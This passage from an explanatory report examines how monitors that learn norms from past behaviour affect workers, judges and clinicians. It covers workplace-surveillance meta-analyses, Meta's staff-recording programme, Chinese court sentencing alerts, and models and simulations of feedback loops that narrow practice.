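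Patients' outcomes or expert reviews could help, but the hospital would need to collect some of that evidence before turning on the alerts. The tennis researchers could measure the change in officials' calls only because Hawk-Eye had been recording before players could challenge calls.

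## Surveys, interviews and incident reports from workplaces and courts

A camera can measure whether a tennis ball landed out, but not whether a message was disloyal or a prison sentence too long. Experiments on real staff are also rare. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 63 studies of workplace monitoring, of which only three were experiments in real workplaces. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, interviews and news reports, which show how people feel about monitoring better than they show how it changes their work.

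### How workplace monitors learn what is normal

Employers can now record keystrokes, emails, locations and the pitch of a conversation with a customer, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. A tool that learns its norm from such records first turns them into numbers, such as how many files an employee opened each day and what share of their messages left the company. For video, another model has to produce the numbers, for example by estimating how long someone was at their desk. The tool then learns the usual range of each number for that employee, or for everyone in the same role, and scores each new day by how far its numbers fall outside that range. High scores may go to a security team if the employer is looking for theft, to compliance staff for illegal trading, or to a manager for low output.

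Software that screens messages can also learn from human judgements. Suppose a bank's compliance staff have marked 50,000 old messages as harmless or worth investigating. A model can learn which wording and circumstances went with each mark, then estimate the chance that staff would want to investigate a new message. If staff never noticed a certain way of hinting at inside information, the model will probably miss it too.

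Many workplace tools apply a written rule instead of a norm learned from people. Burger King's chatbot Patty, which runs in employees' headsets, tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you".

Insider-threat detection shows how hard it is to find rare misconduct with a learned baseline. The reduced version of the Wells Fargo design that Ghantasala and colleagues tested would rate a record from the simulated attack as more suspicious than an ordinary one 73% of the time. Suppose a company has 100,000 logins a month, 20 of them by a thief, and the scores for honest and dishonest logins follow bell curves of the same width. A system that separates the two equally well would then produce roughly these results:

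| Threshold | Honest logins flagged | Thief's logins flagged | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of honest logins | 1,000 | 1.4 | 700 |
| Flags 10% of honest logins | 10,000 | 6.8 | 1,500 |

A full system would combine more signals and might do much better, but it would need to be far more accurate for most of its flags to be right. To catch half of the thief's logins and have half of its flags be correct, it could flag only about one honest login in 10,000. A security team might tolerate many false alarms if it checks them quietly against other records. But if each flag went straight to a manager, hundreds of honest employees could come under suspicion for every correct flag.

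### Performance, stress and job satisfaction

Research on electronic monitoring covers tools from call-centre software to cameras, and much of it predates systems that learn a baseline. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier. The pooled studies are therefore better evidence about the effects of being monitored than about the effects of a learned norm.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that organisations that monitor more openly and less invasively can expect better attitudes from their workers. According to Scientific American, Ravid's 2022 meta-analysis of studies covering more than 23,000 people found no correlation between monitoring and performance, and found that every type of monitoring tended to increase stress.

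Siegel and colleagues reached similar conclusions from 70 independent samples:

| Outcome | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half of its workers and stress followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

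The correlations also vary widely between studies. Siegel and colleagues' estimates of this variation imply that the true correlation between monitoring and performance would fall between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95% of settings. For stress, the range is about −0.2 to 0.5. Monitoring could therefore help performance in some jobs and harm it in others, even though the average correlation is close to zero.

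The increase in counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting company resources or humiliating colleagues, is surprising because employers monitor staff partly to prevent it. Better detection can't explain the increase, since the studies relied on reports from employees and their co-workers. Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees may retaliate because they see monitoring as a sign of distrust. Employers may also be more likely to monitor workplaces that already have problems. Only one study of this outcome took place in a laboratory, where researchers can control who is monitored.

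Some monitoring systems give employees feedback, which makes them more like the alerts that clinicians and drivers receive. These systems had a stronger relationship with dissatisfaction and stress:

| Outcome | Correlation with feedback | Correlation without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Neither performance figure differed clearly from zero, but in the trucking trial and at Penda, conduct improved when people also received coaching. Feedback may therefore be both the most useful part of monitoring and the part staff like least. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in many other ways. Field research on monitoring also focuses heavily on call centres, where work is highly standardised.

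Laboratory studies found no correlation between monitoring and stress (0.00), while studies in real workplaces found a small one (0.16). In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. They had no job to lose, so we can infer little from their calmness about how an employee would feel after a year of monitoring.

König (2024) also concluded in a later review, *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, that the overall effect on performance appears neutral. König co-wrote the 2022 analysis, and all these reviews probably draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. König told Scientific American that workers may briefly try harder but tend to return to their normal routines.

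A single average is of limited use to an employer, as a 2020 study described in Scientific American shows. Electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash, possibly because they hurried to finish within the permitted time. An employer who looked only at driving hours would have seen an improvement.

The other study, from 2024, involved remote workers on Upwork, a freelancing website. When top performers were allowed, without explanation, to turn off monitoring software, their productivity fell by nearly 20%. It did not fall when they were told they had earned the choice through impressive work. The software was optional in both cases, so the drop must have depended on how workers understood the offer.

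### The limits of surveys and company results

Newer surveys mostly agree that people dislike monitoring, especially when a superior can see the results. FAU's *Article published* (2025), a notice from a German university, summarises a study in which Mauren Wolff, Cornelia Niessen and colleagues asked 886 people to react to imagined workplaces. When managers had access to the data, participants saw monitoring as a greater invasion of privacy, felt more anxious about evaluation and were less willing to accept it. This supports showing some flags only to the employee. But the study can't show whether people would get used to the system, work differently or resign, because participants only imagined a workplace for a few minutes.

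In a 2024 survey of more than 3,500 Canadian workers about their own jobs, those who believed their employer was monitoring them reported more pressure and stress, and less autonomy and privacy. Monitoring may cause stress, but stressed workers may also be more likely to notice a camera or suspect that a manager reads their messages. Since the same person reports both the monitoring and the stress, a bad week could lead them to report more of both, and surveying more people would not fix this.

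Employers also tend to introduce monitoring together with other changes. A review of 39 papers and reports by PEROSH (2025), a network of European workplace safety research institutes, links the use of software to manage workers to excessive workloads, time pressure and less control over one's work. If a warehouse starts timing every parcel and raises its targets in the same month, a survey of its workers can't separate the stress of being timed from the stress of working faster. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 with performance targets and −0.08 without them.

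Case studies from employers and vendors have the opposite bias, since companies have more reason to publish successes than failures. According to Scientific American, an Australian mining company found that headbands that track brainwaves helped reduce fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. The headbands may well have worked, but without similar mines for comparison, it is hard to know how many accidents they prevented.

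Chance alone can make a monitoring system look effective. Suppose a mine averages four fatigue accidents a year, and they occur independently. In about one year in 20, it will have eight or more by chance. If managers buy a monitoring system after such a year, accidents will probably fall by about half the next year even if the system does nothing. A vendor with 100 customers of this kind could expect about five such cases a year to advertise.

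The monitor itself can also supply the measure of success. Ravid told Scientific American that employees find creative ways around monitoring, which can include tapping the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch. Software that counts keystrokes would record such an employee as active, much as Tesla's steering sensor accepted a knee on the wheel. Customer complaints, or errors found by an auditor, would be a better measure.

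### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would record how its American employees use their computers, in order to train AI agents to do office tasks on their own. The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a list of work apps and websites (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). Meta said that models were good at coding but struggled with simple things such as dropdown menus, and a spokesperson said that they "need real examples of how people actually use" computers.

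Meta did not design its Model Capability Initiative to flag anyone, and it said it would use the data only to train AI. But the recordings were demonstrations in the same sense as a hospital's drug orders, and a memo told employees that they could help just by doing their daily work. A log used to train an agent to complete an expense form could also be used to train a monitor to recognize how long an employee normally takes to do it, so employees had to trust the company to keep its promise.

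Many Meta employees disliked the arrangement. At first they could not opt out, and they worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Some feared that they were training their own replacements, at a time when Meta was preparing to cut up to 20% of its workforce.

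In May protesters left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and in toilets at several American offices. The flyers called the software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and cited American workers' legal right to organise for better conditions (TNW, 2026). More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to scrap the programme. The petition shows that opposition was widespread, but it doesn't show what the other employees thought.

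Meta made concessions on 2 June, according to *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026). Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. Meta also reduced the software's effect on battery life, after employees complained that it made their home internet usage spike. Opponents of the programme still wanted Meta to end it.

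Meta suspended the programme about three weeks later, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recorded data, including private conversations. OECD's *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak* (2026) adds that performance metrics were also exposed. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of the data, according to *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. In September, Business Standard reported that the programme was still suspended and that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had not said whether it had trained any models on the recordings.

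The pause button would also have affected what a model could learn. If employees pause the recording whenever they open an immigration file, an agent trained on the data will have few examples of careful handling to learn from, and a monitor trained on the same data might treat opening such a file as unusual. Letting people opt out protects their privacy but makes the recordings less representative of the work.

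The case also shows why counts of AI incidents are hard to interpret. The OECD keeps a database that uses an AI classifier to label news stories. An event is an "incident" if harm has occurred and a "hazard" if harm is only plausible. OECD's *Meta's Employee Monitoring for AI Training Sparks Privacy Concerns and Staff Protests* includes 11 articles about the launch of the software. The classifier labelled eight as hazards and three as incidents, although they covered the same programme in the same few days. In the three labelled as incidents, it treated employees' distress or loss of privacy as harm that had already happened.

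### Similar cases and deviation alerts in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have used software to help with sentencing since at least 2006, when a district court in Shandong province introduced a program it had developed with a technology company, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025). The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, later told judges to search for similar cases before ruling. Du explains on the website China Justice Observer that the aim was to make judges apply consistent standards to similar cases.

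In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo uses fieldwork and documents to describe how court software monitors judges' rulings. Before ruling, judges must search for similar cases, which the software selects. Internal court authorities, rather than the law, often decide what makes a case similar. If a judge's draft departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, the system raises an alert, and some systems also propose a correction. The judge must justify the departure to the court's leaders before going ahead.

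A simple version of such an alert could work like a personal baseline, but compare the draft sentence with the average in similar cases. Suppose sentences for similar thefts average 24 months, with a standard deviation of four months. A draft sentence of 12 months is three standard deviations below the average and would trigger an alert at most thresholds. The judge may have been careless or taken a bribe, or the defendant may have stolen to pay for a child's operation and turned themselves in the next day. If the software has no field for the operation, it will flag this judge's sentence just as it would a corrupt judge's.

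The choice of similar cases can matter as much as the threshold. If the authorities group this case with other thefts by people in desperate need, the average might be 14 months, and a 12-month sentence would look ordinary. Whoever decides which cases count as similar therefore has considerable influence over which judges have to explain their sentences, even without changing the law or any past ruling.

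In some courts the software also drafts the judgment. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province told Luo that their system offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room to add their own views. Luo describes these systems as experimental but growing rapidly.

Other accounts support the claim that courts use such technology to supervise judges. *China's Grand Design of People's Smart Courts* found that courts use AI to strengthen hierarchical control and to improve the formal quality of the law. The Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, which analyses an official report from 2020, also found that control and supervision tend to be increasing. It found no typical smart court, so the practices Luo describes may be much stricter in some places than in others.

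Official claims about the technology are harder to assess. Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that, according to the Supreme People's Court, AI has a role in every verdict. A report on the courts' use of AI said the technology had cut judges' workload by more than a third. These claims cover how widely courts use the software and how much work it saves, but not whether its warnings lead to better judgments.

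### How Shanghai's prosecutors use the 206 system

Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* uses data from Shanghai's prosecution service to study how the city's "206" system, which applies a norm learned from past verdicts, affects decisions. Its users are mainly prosecutors. The software considers more than 50 facts, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. It then finds similar past cases and recommends a sentence. The prosecutor can then recommend a sentence to the judge.

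The software also influences negotiations before trial. In China, 87% of criminal cases now involve a procedure in which suspects can receive a lighter sentence for admitting guilt. A prosecutor may show the suspect that the system predicts a sentence of three to five years, then offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it, so they have no practical way to check whether the software matched the suspect with the right cases.

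Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. Wu and Lin also say the system appears to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentencing more consistent.

The higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the sentences were fairer. Judges who have been too harsh on a certain crime may readily accept an equally harsh recommendation, just as doctors may readily accept alerts based on their own habits.

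Prosecutors may also use the system more often in simple cases. Suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complex ones, with or without AI. If simple cases made up 86% of those with AI support and 52% of the rest, the acceptance rates would be

(0.86 × 80%) + (0.14 × 50%) = 75.8%

(0.52 × 80%) + (0.48 × 50%) = 65.6%

These match the real figures exactly, although the software has no effect in this example. The same difference in cases could explain some of the time saved. A fairer test would assign the software to similar cases at random and have experienced judges review the recommendations without knowing which ones came from the software.

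Wu and Lin's fieldwork points to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Prosecutors who saw the system's recommendation first found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified doing so. The software also let people shift blame for a mistake to the algorithm, its developer or someone else who had relied on it. A prosecutor who follows the recommendation therefore takes less personal risk than one who rejects it.

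### Consistency and the pressure to conform

The best argument for comparing judges is that people who commit the same crime should get similar sentences, whichever judge they appear before. A defendant sees only one sentence, and a judge may never learn that colleagues are more lenient. Suppose a court assigns thefts to judges at random, and over several hundred cases one judge's sentences average 18 months and another's 30. Differences between the cases can't plausibly explain the gap, so some defendants are spending an extra year in prison because of the judge they happened to get. A system that learns from past rulings can reveal such gaps.

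Making sentences more consistent doesn't necessarily make them right, however. A common way to measure error separates the two problems:

average squared error = (average sentence − right sentence)² + (standard deviation)²

Suppose the right sentence for a certain theft is 18 months, but judges give 24 on average, with a standard deviation of six. The average squared error is 36 + 36 = 72. If alerts reduce the standard deviation to two, the error falls to 36 + 4 = 40. This removes most of the luck from sentencing, but the average sentence is still six months too long, and fewer judges now give the right one. Few systems would have flagged an 18-month sentence when it was one standard deviation below the average, but once the new judgments enter the database, it is three below.

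A court could reduce large disparities by showing judges once a year how their sentences compare with those of colleagues who hear similar cases, much as Penda told clinicians how they ranked. A judge whose average sentence was far too high would find out, but could still give an unusual sentence in an unusual case without asking anyone. This would probably correct fewer individual mistakes than an alert on every draft sentence, and judges might still worry about their ranking.

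Chinese policy formally leaves the decision with the judge. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court adopted the principle that AI should only assist in trials, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). But the duty to explain any departure from the usual sentence makes this freedom harder to use. A judge with a heavy workload can accept the usual sentence immediately, or write a justification and hope that the court's leaders agree. Even judges who are sure of their decision may accept the usual sentence when the difference seems small. Judges may move towards the decision that is easiest to defend, as tennis officials changed their calls when one kind of mistake became easier to challenge.

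Luo argues that the alerts create a presumption against independent reasoning. Judges may start with a recommended outcome and look for precedents to support it, and complex cases may have to fit standard templates. Appeals may also lose some of their value, because the first decision carries the authority of the algorithm. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". This is good evidence of the court's aims for the technology. But Luo does not report how many judges took part in the fieldwork or how often they changed a draft after an alert, so how much the alerts affect decisions is unknown.

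The software's effects are also hard to separate from those of the institution around it. Chinese judges answered to court leaders before the alerts existed, and an equally strict leader could demand explanations after reading the drafts. The software makes such supervision much less work, because a leader no longer has to read every judgment to find the unusual ones. *Bridging or Widening the Gap* (Bao, 2026) uses policy documents, a patent and reports from courts and prosecutors to trace how such systems turn a vague expectation of "case quality" into indicators and thresholds. It is harder for a judge to dispute a threshold that somebody else has already set than to argue with a superior about what quality means.

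Courts could measure the pressure to conform by generating the alerts for all judges but hiding them from a randomly chosen group, as Penda did with its clinicians. If the judges who saw the alerts changed many more of their drafts than the others did, reviewers who didn't know which version came first could assess whether the changes were improvements. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

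Wu and Lin suggest requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. This should reduce anchoring on the system's number. It would do less about deviation alerts, which appear after the judge has formed an independent opinion and written a draft. The pressure then comes from having to defend that opinion to the court's leaders.

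## Mathematical models and simulations of feedback loops

If judges move their sentences closer to the usual sentence, software that later learns from those sentences will treat a narrower range as normal. The same feedback loop can arise wherever a monitoring system is retrained on conduct that its own flags have changed. Hardly any studies have followed a real workplace through several rounds of flagging and retraining, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulations.

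Suppose doctors give a drug to 80 of every 100 similar patients. The monitor flags the 20 omissions, and doctors accept half of the alerts, so that year's records show 90 patients on the drug. After retraining, the model estimates a 90% probability that a similar patient will get the drug, so the anomaly score for leaving it out rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The alerts now look more certain, although no new medical evidence has appeared.

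The total in later years depends on how many patients doctors give the drug to without an alert. If that number remains 80, alerts bring the total to 90 each year, and it stays at 90. But doctors may learn from alerts, as the falling number of red alerts at Penda suggests. If they start each year at the previous year's total, the total rises to 95, then 97.5, and approaches 100.

### Stable models and good models

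Computer scientists call this performative prediction, which means that deploying a model shifts the data on which people later judge it. The field began with a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, according to a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. In its notation, θ is a model, D(θ) is the data that appear once that model is in use, and the risk is the average prediction error. A model is performatively stable if no other model would predict better on the data that it has helped to produce:

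θ_stable minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable))

Retraining a stable model therefore gives the same model. In the drug example, the model that predicts 90% is stable if doctors keep giving the drug to 80 patients unprompted.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest risk when each candidate is tested on the data that it would itself produce:

θ_optimal minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other, though Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stable and optimal models are close under some conditions. Stability is much easier to check. A hospital can retrain its model and see whether it changes, but to find the optimal model it would have to know how doctors would respond to every possible model.

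Neither property means that patients are better off, because the risk measures only prediction errors. The model that predicts 90% is stable whether the ten extra patients needed the drug or were harmed by it. If doctors tired of the alerts and gave all 100 patients the drug, a model that predicted 100% would never be wrong and so would be optimal by this measure.

A harmful model can even become more accurate once it is in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. The centre trains a model to predict six-month survival and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Patients with those tumours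 lose the treatment and die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model separates the two groups even better than before.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, if a model's predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after deployment, then the model has changed nothing and was useless for decisions. A hospital that checks only accuracy could therefore keep a harmful model or scrap a helpful one.

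Retraining doesn't necessarily correct a model's errors. A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) began with an unbiased model on an online platform, where each recommendation made the predicted response more likely. After about 10,000 steps of retraining, the model's errors settled at about 0.2 in one direction for one group of users and 0.2 in the opposite direction for another.

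### How a norm narrows

An invented example shows how norm entrenchment can develop. Suppose the doses that doctors choose for similar patients follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. A monitor flags everyone more than two spreads from the average, which is about 4.6% of doctors, and all of them move to the average. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, falls from 1 to

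0.954 − (4 × 0.054) = 0.74

Here 0.954 is the share of doctors within two standard deviations of the average, and 0.054 is the height of the bell curve at the threshold. The new standard deviation is the square root of 0.74, or 0.86.

Now suppose that practice forms a new bell curve after each round and the monitor retrains on it. The threshold moves inwards to two of the new, smaller spreads, and the variance shrinks by the same proportion again. The result depends on how many doctors comply and on whether anything adds new variation, such as newly hired doctors or fresh research:

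| Assumption | Spread after 1 round | After 5 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged doctors comply | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Half comply | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0 |
| All comply, and new variation adds 0.1 to the variance each round | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Half comply, with the same new variation | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

If doctors complied fully and no new variation arose, the monitor would by then flag any dose that differed from the average by more than 0.94 times the original spread. About a third of doctors prescribed such doses before the monitor was introduced. The monitor would still flag 4.6% of doctors in every round because it measures them against the current spread, so a hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would not notice the change.

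The example makes several assumptions that may not hold. If doctors who had not been flagged kept their old doses, and doses did not form a bell curve again, the spread after five rounds would be 0.61 instead of 0.47. If flagged doctors changed their doses only enough to reach the threshold, as Tesla drivers learned to do just enough for the steering sensor, it would be 0.81. Doctors with alert fatigue might not change their doses at all. If the hospital never retrained the monitor, the threshold would stay at twice the original spread, so the flags would have less and less effect.

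The data can also stop varying, because a rule based on the model may prevent anyone from trying the alternative. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs are failing. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model puts the chance for such patients at zero. The technology may meanwhile have improved enough to save some such patients, but the hospital has no recent cases to show this.

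### When the loop spreads a better norm

The same narrowing is useful if the average practice is right and most departures from it are mistakes. Doctors would forget a drug less often, and the retrained model would better recognise the remaining omissions.

There is also a mathematical reason to think that retraining need not run away from the facts. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that some part of what people do does not depend on the model:

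average outcome = α × stable signal + β × model's prediction

If clicks on a website depend 10% on an item's quality and 90% on the prediction that decides how prominently the site displays it, then α is 0.1 and β is 0.9. Each retraining removes a tenth of the model's error, so the predictions eventually reflect quality, even though the model started with nine times as much influence as quality.

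At that rate, reducing the error to a tenth of its original size takes 22 retrainings. For a hospital that retrains annually, that is 22 years, which may be too long to help because the best treatment would probably change in the meantime. If β is 1 or more, ordinary retraining does not settle on the signal. Hardt shows that developers can fix this by shrinking the predictions or rescaling them after each round, but they then recover only the ranking of the options, not their true size. A ranking is enough for a monitor that shows the ten strangest orders of the day, but one that flags a missing drug at a probability of 80% needs the true size.

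The stable signal is also not necessarily good. In a hospital, the part of doctors' conduct that does not depend on the monitor reflects both their knowledge of the patient and their shared habits. Retraining could remove the model's distortions but leave all those habits in place.

Whether a better treatment can spread may depend on how quickly doctors take it up. Suppose a monitor retrains every year and flags any treatment that makes up less than 5% of the previous year's orders. Half of the doctors who use a flagged treatment give it up, while good results win over a fixed number of new doctors:

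share next year = (share this year ÷ 2) + new users

If new users add two percentage points a year to the treatment's share, it rises from 2% to 3%, then 3.5%, and never passes 4%. Without the monitor, it would have reached 20% in ten years. If new users add three points a year, the share rises from 3% to 4.5%, then 5.25%, when the flags stop and the treatment can spread freely. Once the new treatment makes up more than 95% of orders, the monitor starts to flag the old one, which speeds up its disappearance. The loop therefore holds back slow improvements but can help complete a change that most doctors have already made.

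### Early hospital simulations

The published simulations mostly concern models that predict patients' outcomes, such as death, rather than doctors' conduct. This difference affects the direction of the feedback loop. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish self-fulfilling predictions, which help bring about what they predict, from self-negating ones, which help prevent it. A monitor that learns from doctors' orders is usually self-fulfilling, because a doctor who accepts an alert places the order the model expected. A model that warns of death is self-negating if the warning helps the patient survive, and the warning then looks like a false alarm in the record.

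*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop with the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays. A model predicted which patients would die. If it wrongly predicted a death and the clinician believed it, the simulation changed the record to show that the patient had died, as could happen if the patient got painkillers instead of treatment. The simulation then retrained the model on the altered records.

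At first, the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. When clinicians always adopted its predictions, that rate grew with each update. In one version, the usual accuracy score stayed steady while false positives rose. That score depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't change if all patients' predicted risks rise together and more of them cross the threshold. A model that never retrained did better than one that retrained on the altered records. The problem was much smaller when clinicians were more sceptical.

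Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, since few patients would die just because a clinician believed a wrong prediction. The corresponding assumption is realistic for a monitor of conduct, because when a doctor accepts a wrong alert to order a drug, the order enters the record. But it would be unrealistic to assume that doctors accept every alert, since they override many of them.

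In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated a self-negating loop with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. They retrained a model that predicted death in intensive care, and adjusted it after each retraining to catch 90% of deaths. Even when only 5% of its correct warnings prevented a death, the share of survivors it wrongly flagged rose from 40% to 52% on average. When half of the correct warnings prevented a death, the share rose to 59%. These false positives levelled off after two or three retrainings, unlike those in the earlier simulation.

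In the journal version of the study, retraining reduced the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, by 9% to 39%, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

Some of this loss may come from the simulation's further assumption that clinicians would neglect patients the model predicted would survive, and that 1% of those who would otherwise have survived therefore died. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model identifies 90 of them. Preventing 5% of those 90 deaths changes the outcome in four or five records. If the model correctly predicts survival for 540 of the 900 survivors, neglect adds five or six deaths among patients who looked healthy. To keep identifying 90% of deaths, the model must then flag many more healthy-looking patients. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining also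 made the model worse when there was little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

Contaminated records can also affect models built later by other people. In a simulation, a warning about kidney injury prevented some deaths, and a new model trained on the resulting records to predict death raised more false alarms. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, found related problems in real data from King's College Hospital in London, where existing warning systems can make evaluations of newer models misleading. Even if a hospital stopped updating its monitor, the monitor could still influence the hospital's other software through these records.

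These simulations used older kinds of model, but a more capable model would face the same problem, because the records themselves have changed.

### Retraining after real deployment

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025) replaced some of the guesses with observations from a working ward in Toronto. CHARTwatch, a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, has run at St. Michael's Hospital since October 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and checked the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act on alerts they agreed with.

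The researchers then simulated retraining using values based on their observations. The simulation closest to the real ward assumed that 10% of correct alerts prevented the patient from deteriorating. Each retraining lowered the model's usual accuracy score by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated.

This supports the direction of the earlier results but suggests a smaller effect. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, the same kind of score fell by 9.5%, from 0.82 to 0.74, after a single retraining, even though their warnings prevented only half as large a share of the predicted events. The studies' different models and patients, and the assumption about neglect, could explain much of the gap.

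The Toronto study doesn't establish how large the effect is. With only 100 alerts, the true share that prevented harm could easily be half or nearly double the estimate, and the retraining was only simulated. The study is also weak evidence about monitors of conduct, because CHARTwatch's loop is mainly self-negating. A similar study of the Pittsburgh alerts would have to measure how many orders doctors placed because of an alert, then retrain the model with and without those orders.

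### Evidence of lock-in

No published study appears to have tracked how the range of practice in a workplace changes as a monitor is repeatedly retrained. Luo's fieldwork in Chinese courts describes pressure on judges to conform, but it doesn't measure whether sentences became more alike from year to year.

The closest direct test involves chatbots. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn from the people they have influenced. They call it "lock-in" when one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

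Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. People treat that report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, the group fails to reach the truth when

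(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in. A doctor could be wrong to treat an alert as a second opinion, since the alert may largely repeat what the doctor and a few colleagues did last year. The lock-in result leaves out people who check facts for themselves and any knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere, both of which Qiu and colleagues say could pull a group away from lock-in.

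In another set of simulations, 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on subjects such as population decline. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from them. On all four subjects, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The copies had instructions about how much to trust the authority, so the result shows how lock-in could happen but is weak evidence of how readily real people would defer.

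The real-world evidence comes from about 740,000 conversations between people and OpenAI's models in the WildChat dataset. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages and looked for changes on the dates when one GPT version replaced another. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates they could test. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

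Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The topics people raise with a chatbot may also not reflect what they believe. For monitors of conduct, the study is mainly a reason to look for narrowing. The effect could be stronger with these monitors, because they flag each departure from the norm, or weaker, because a doctor, for example, also sees how the patient responds.

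### Comparison groups without alerts

A hospital can hide the alerts for some randomly chosen patients, as the UPMC trial does, to see what doctors do without alerts. This also separates the monitor's influence from that of outside changes, such as a new guideline, which should affect patients with and without alerts.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that withholding a tool's output raises an ethical problem, because it could put patients at risk once clinicians rely on the tool. Withholding it from only a small comparison group limits that risk but provides few examples of rare treatments. If 400 patients a year need a certain drug and the hospital hides alerts for 5% of them, it gets only 20 examples that the alerts didn't influence.

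Doctors who see alerts for some patients may also distort the comparison by remembering those alerts when they treat others. Randomly assigning whole units or hospitals reduces this problem, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

### Marking the records that alerts have changed

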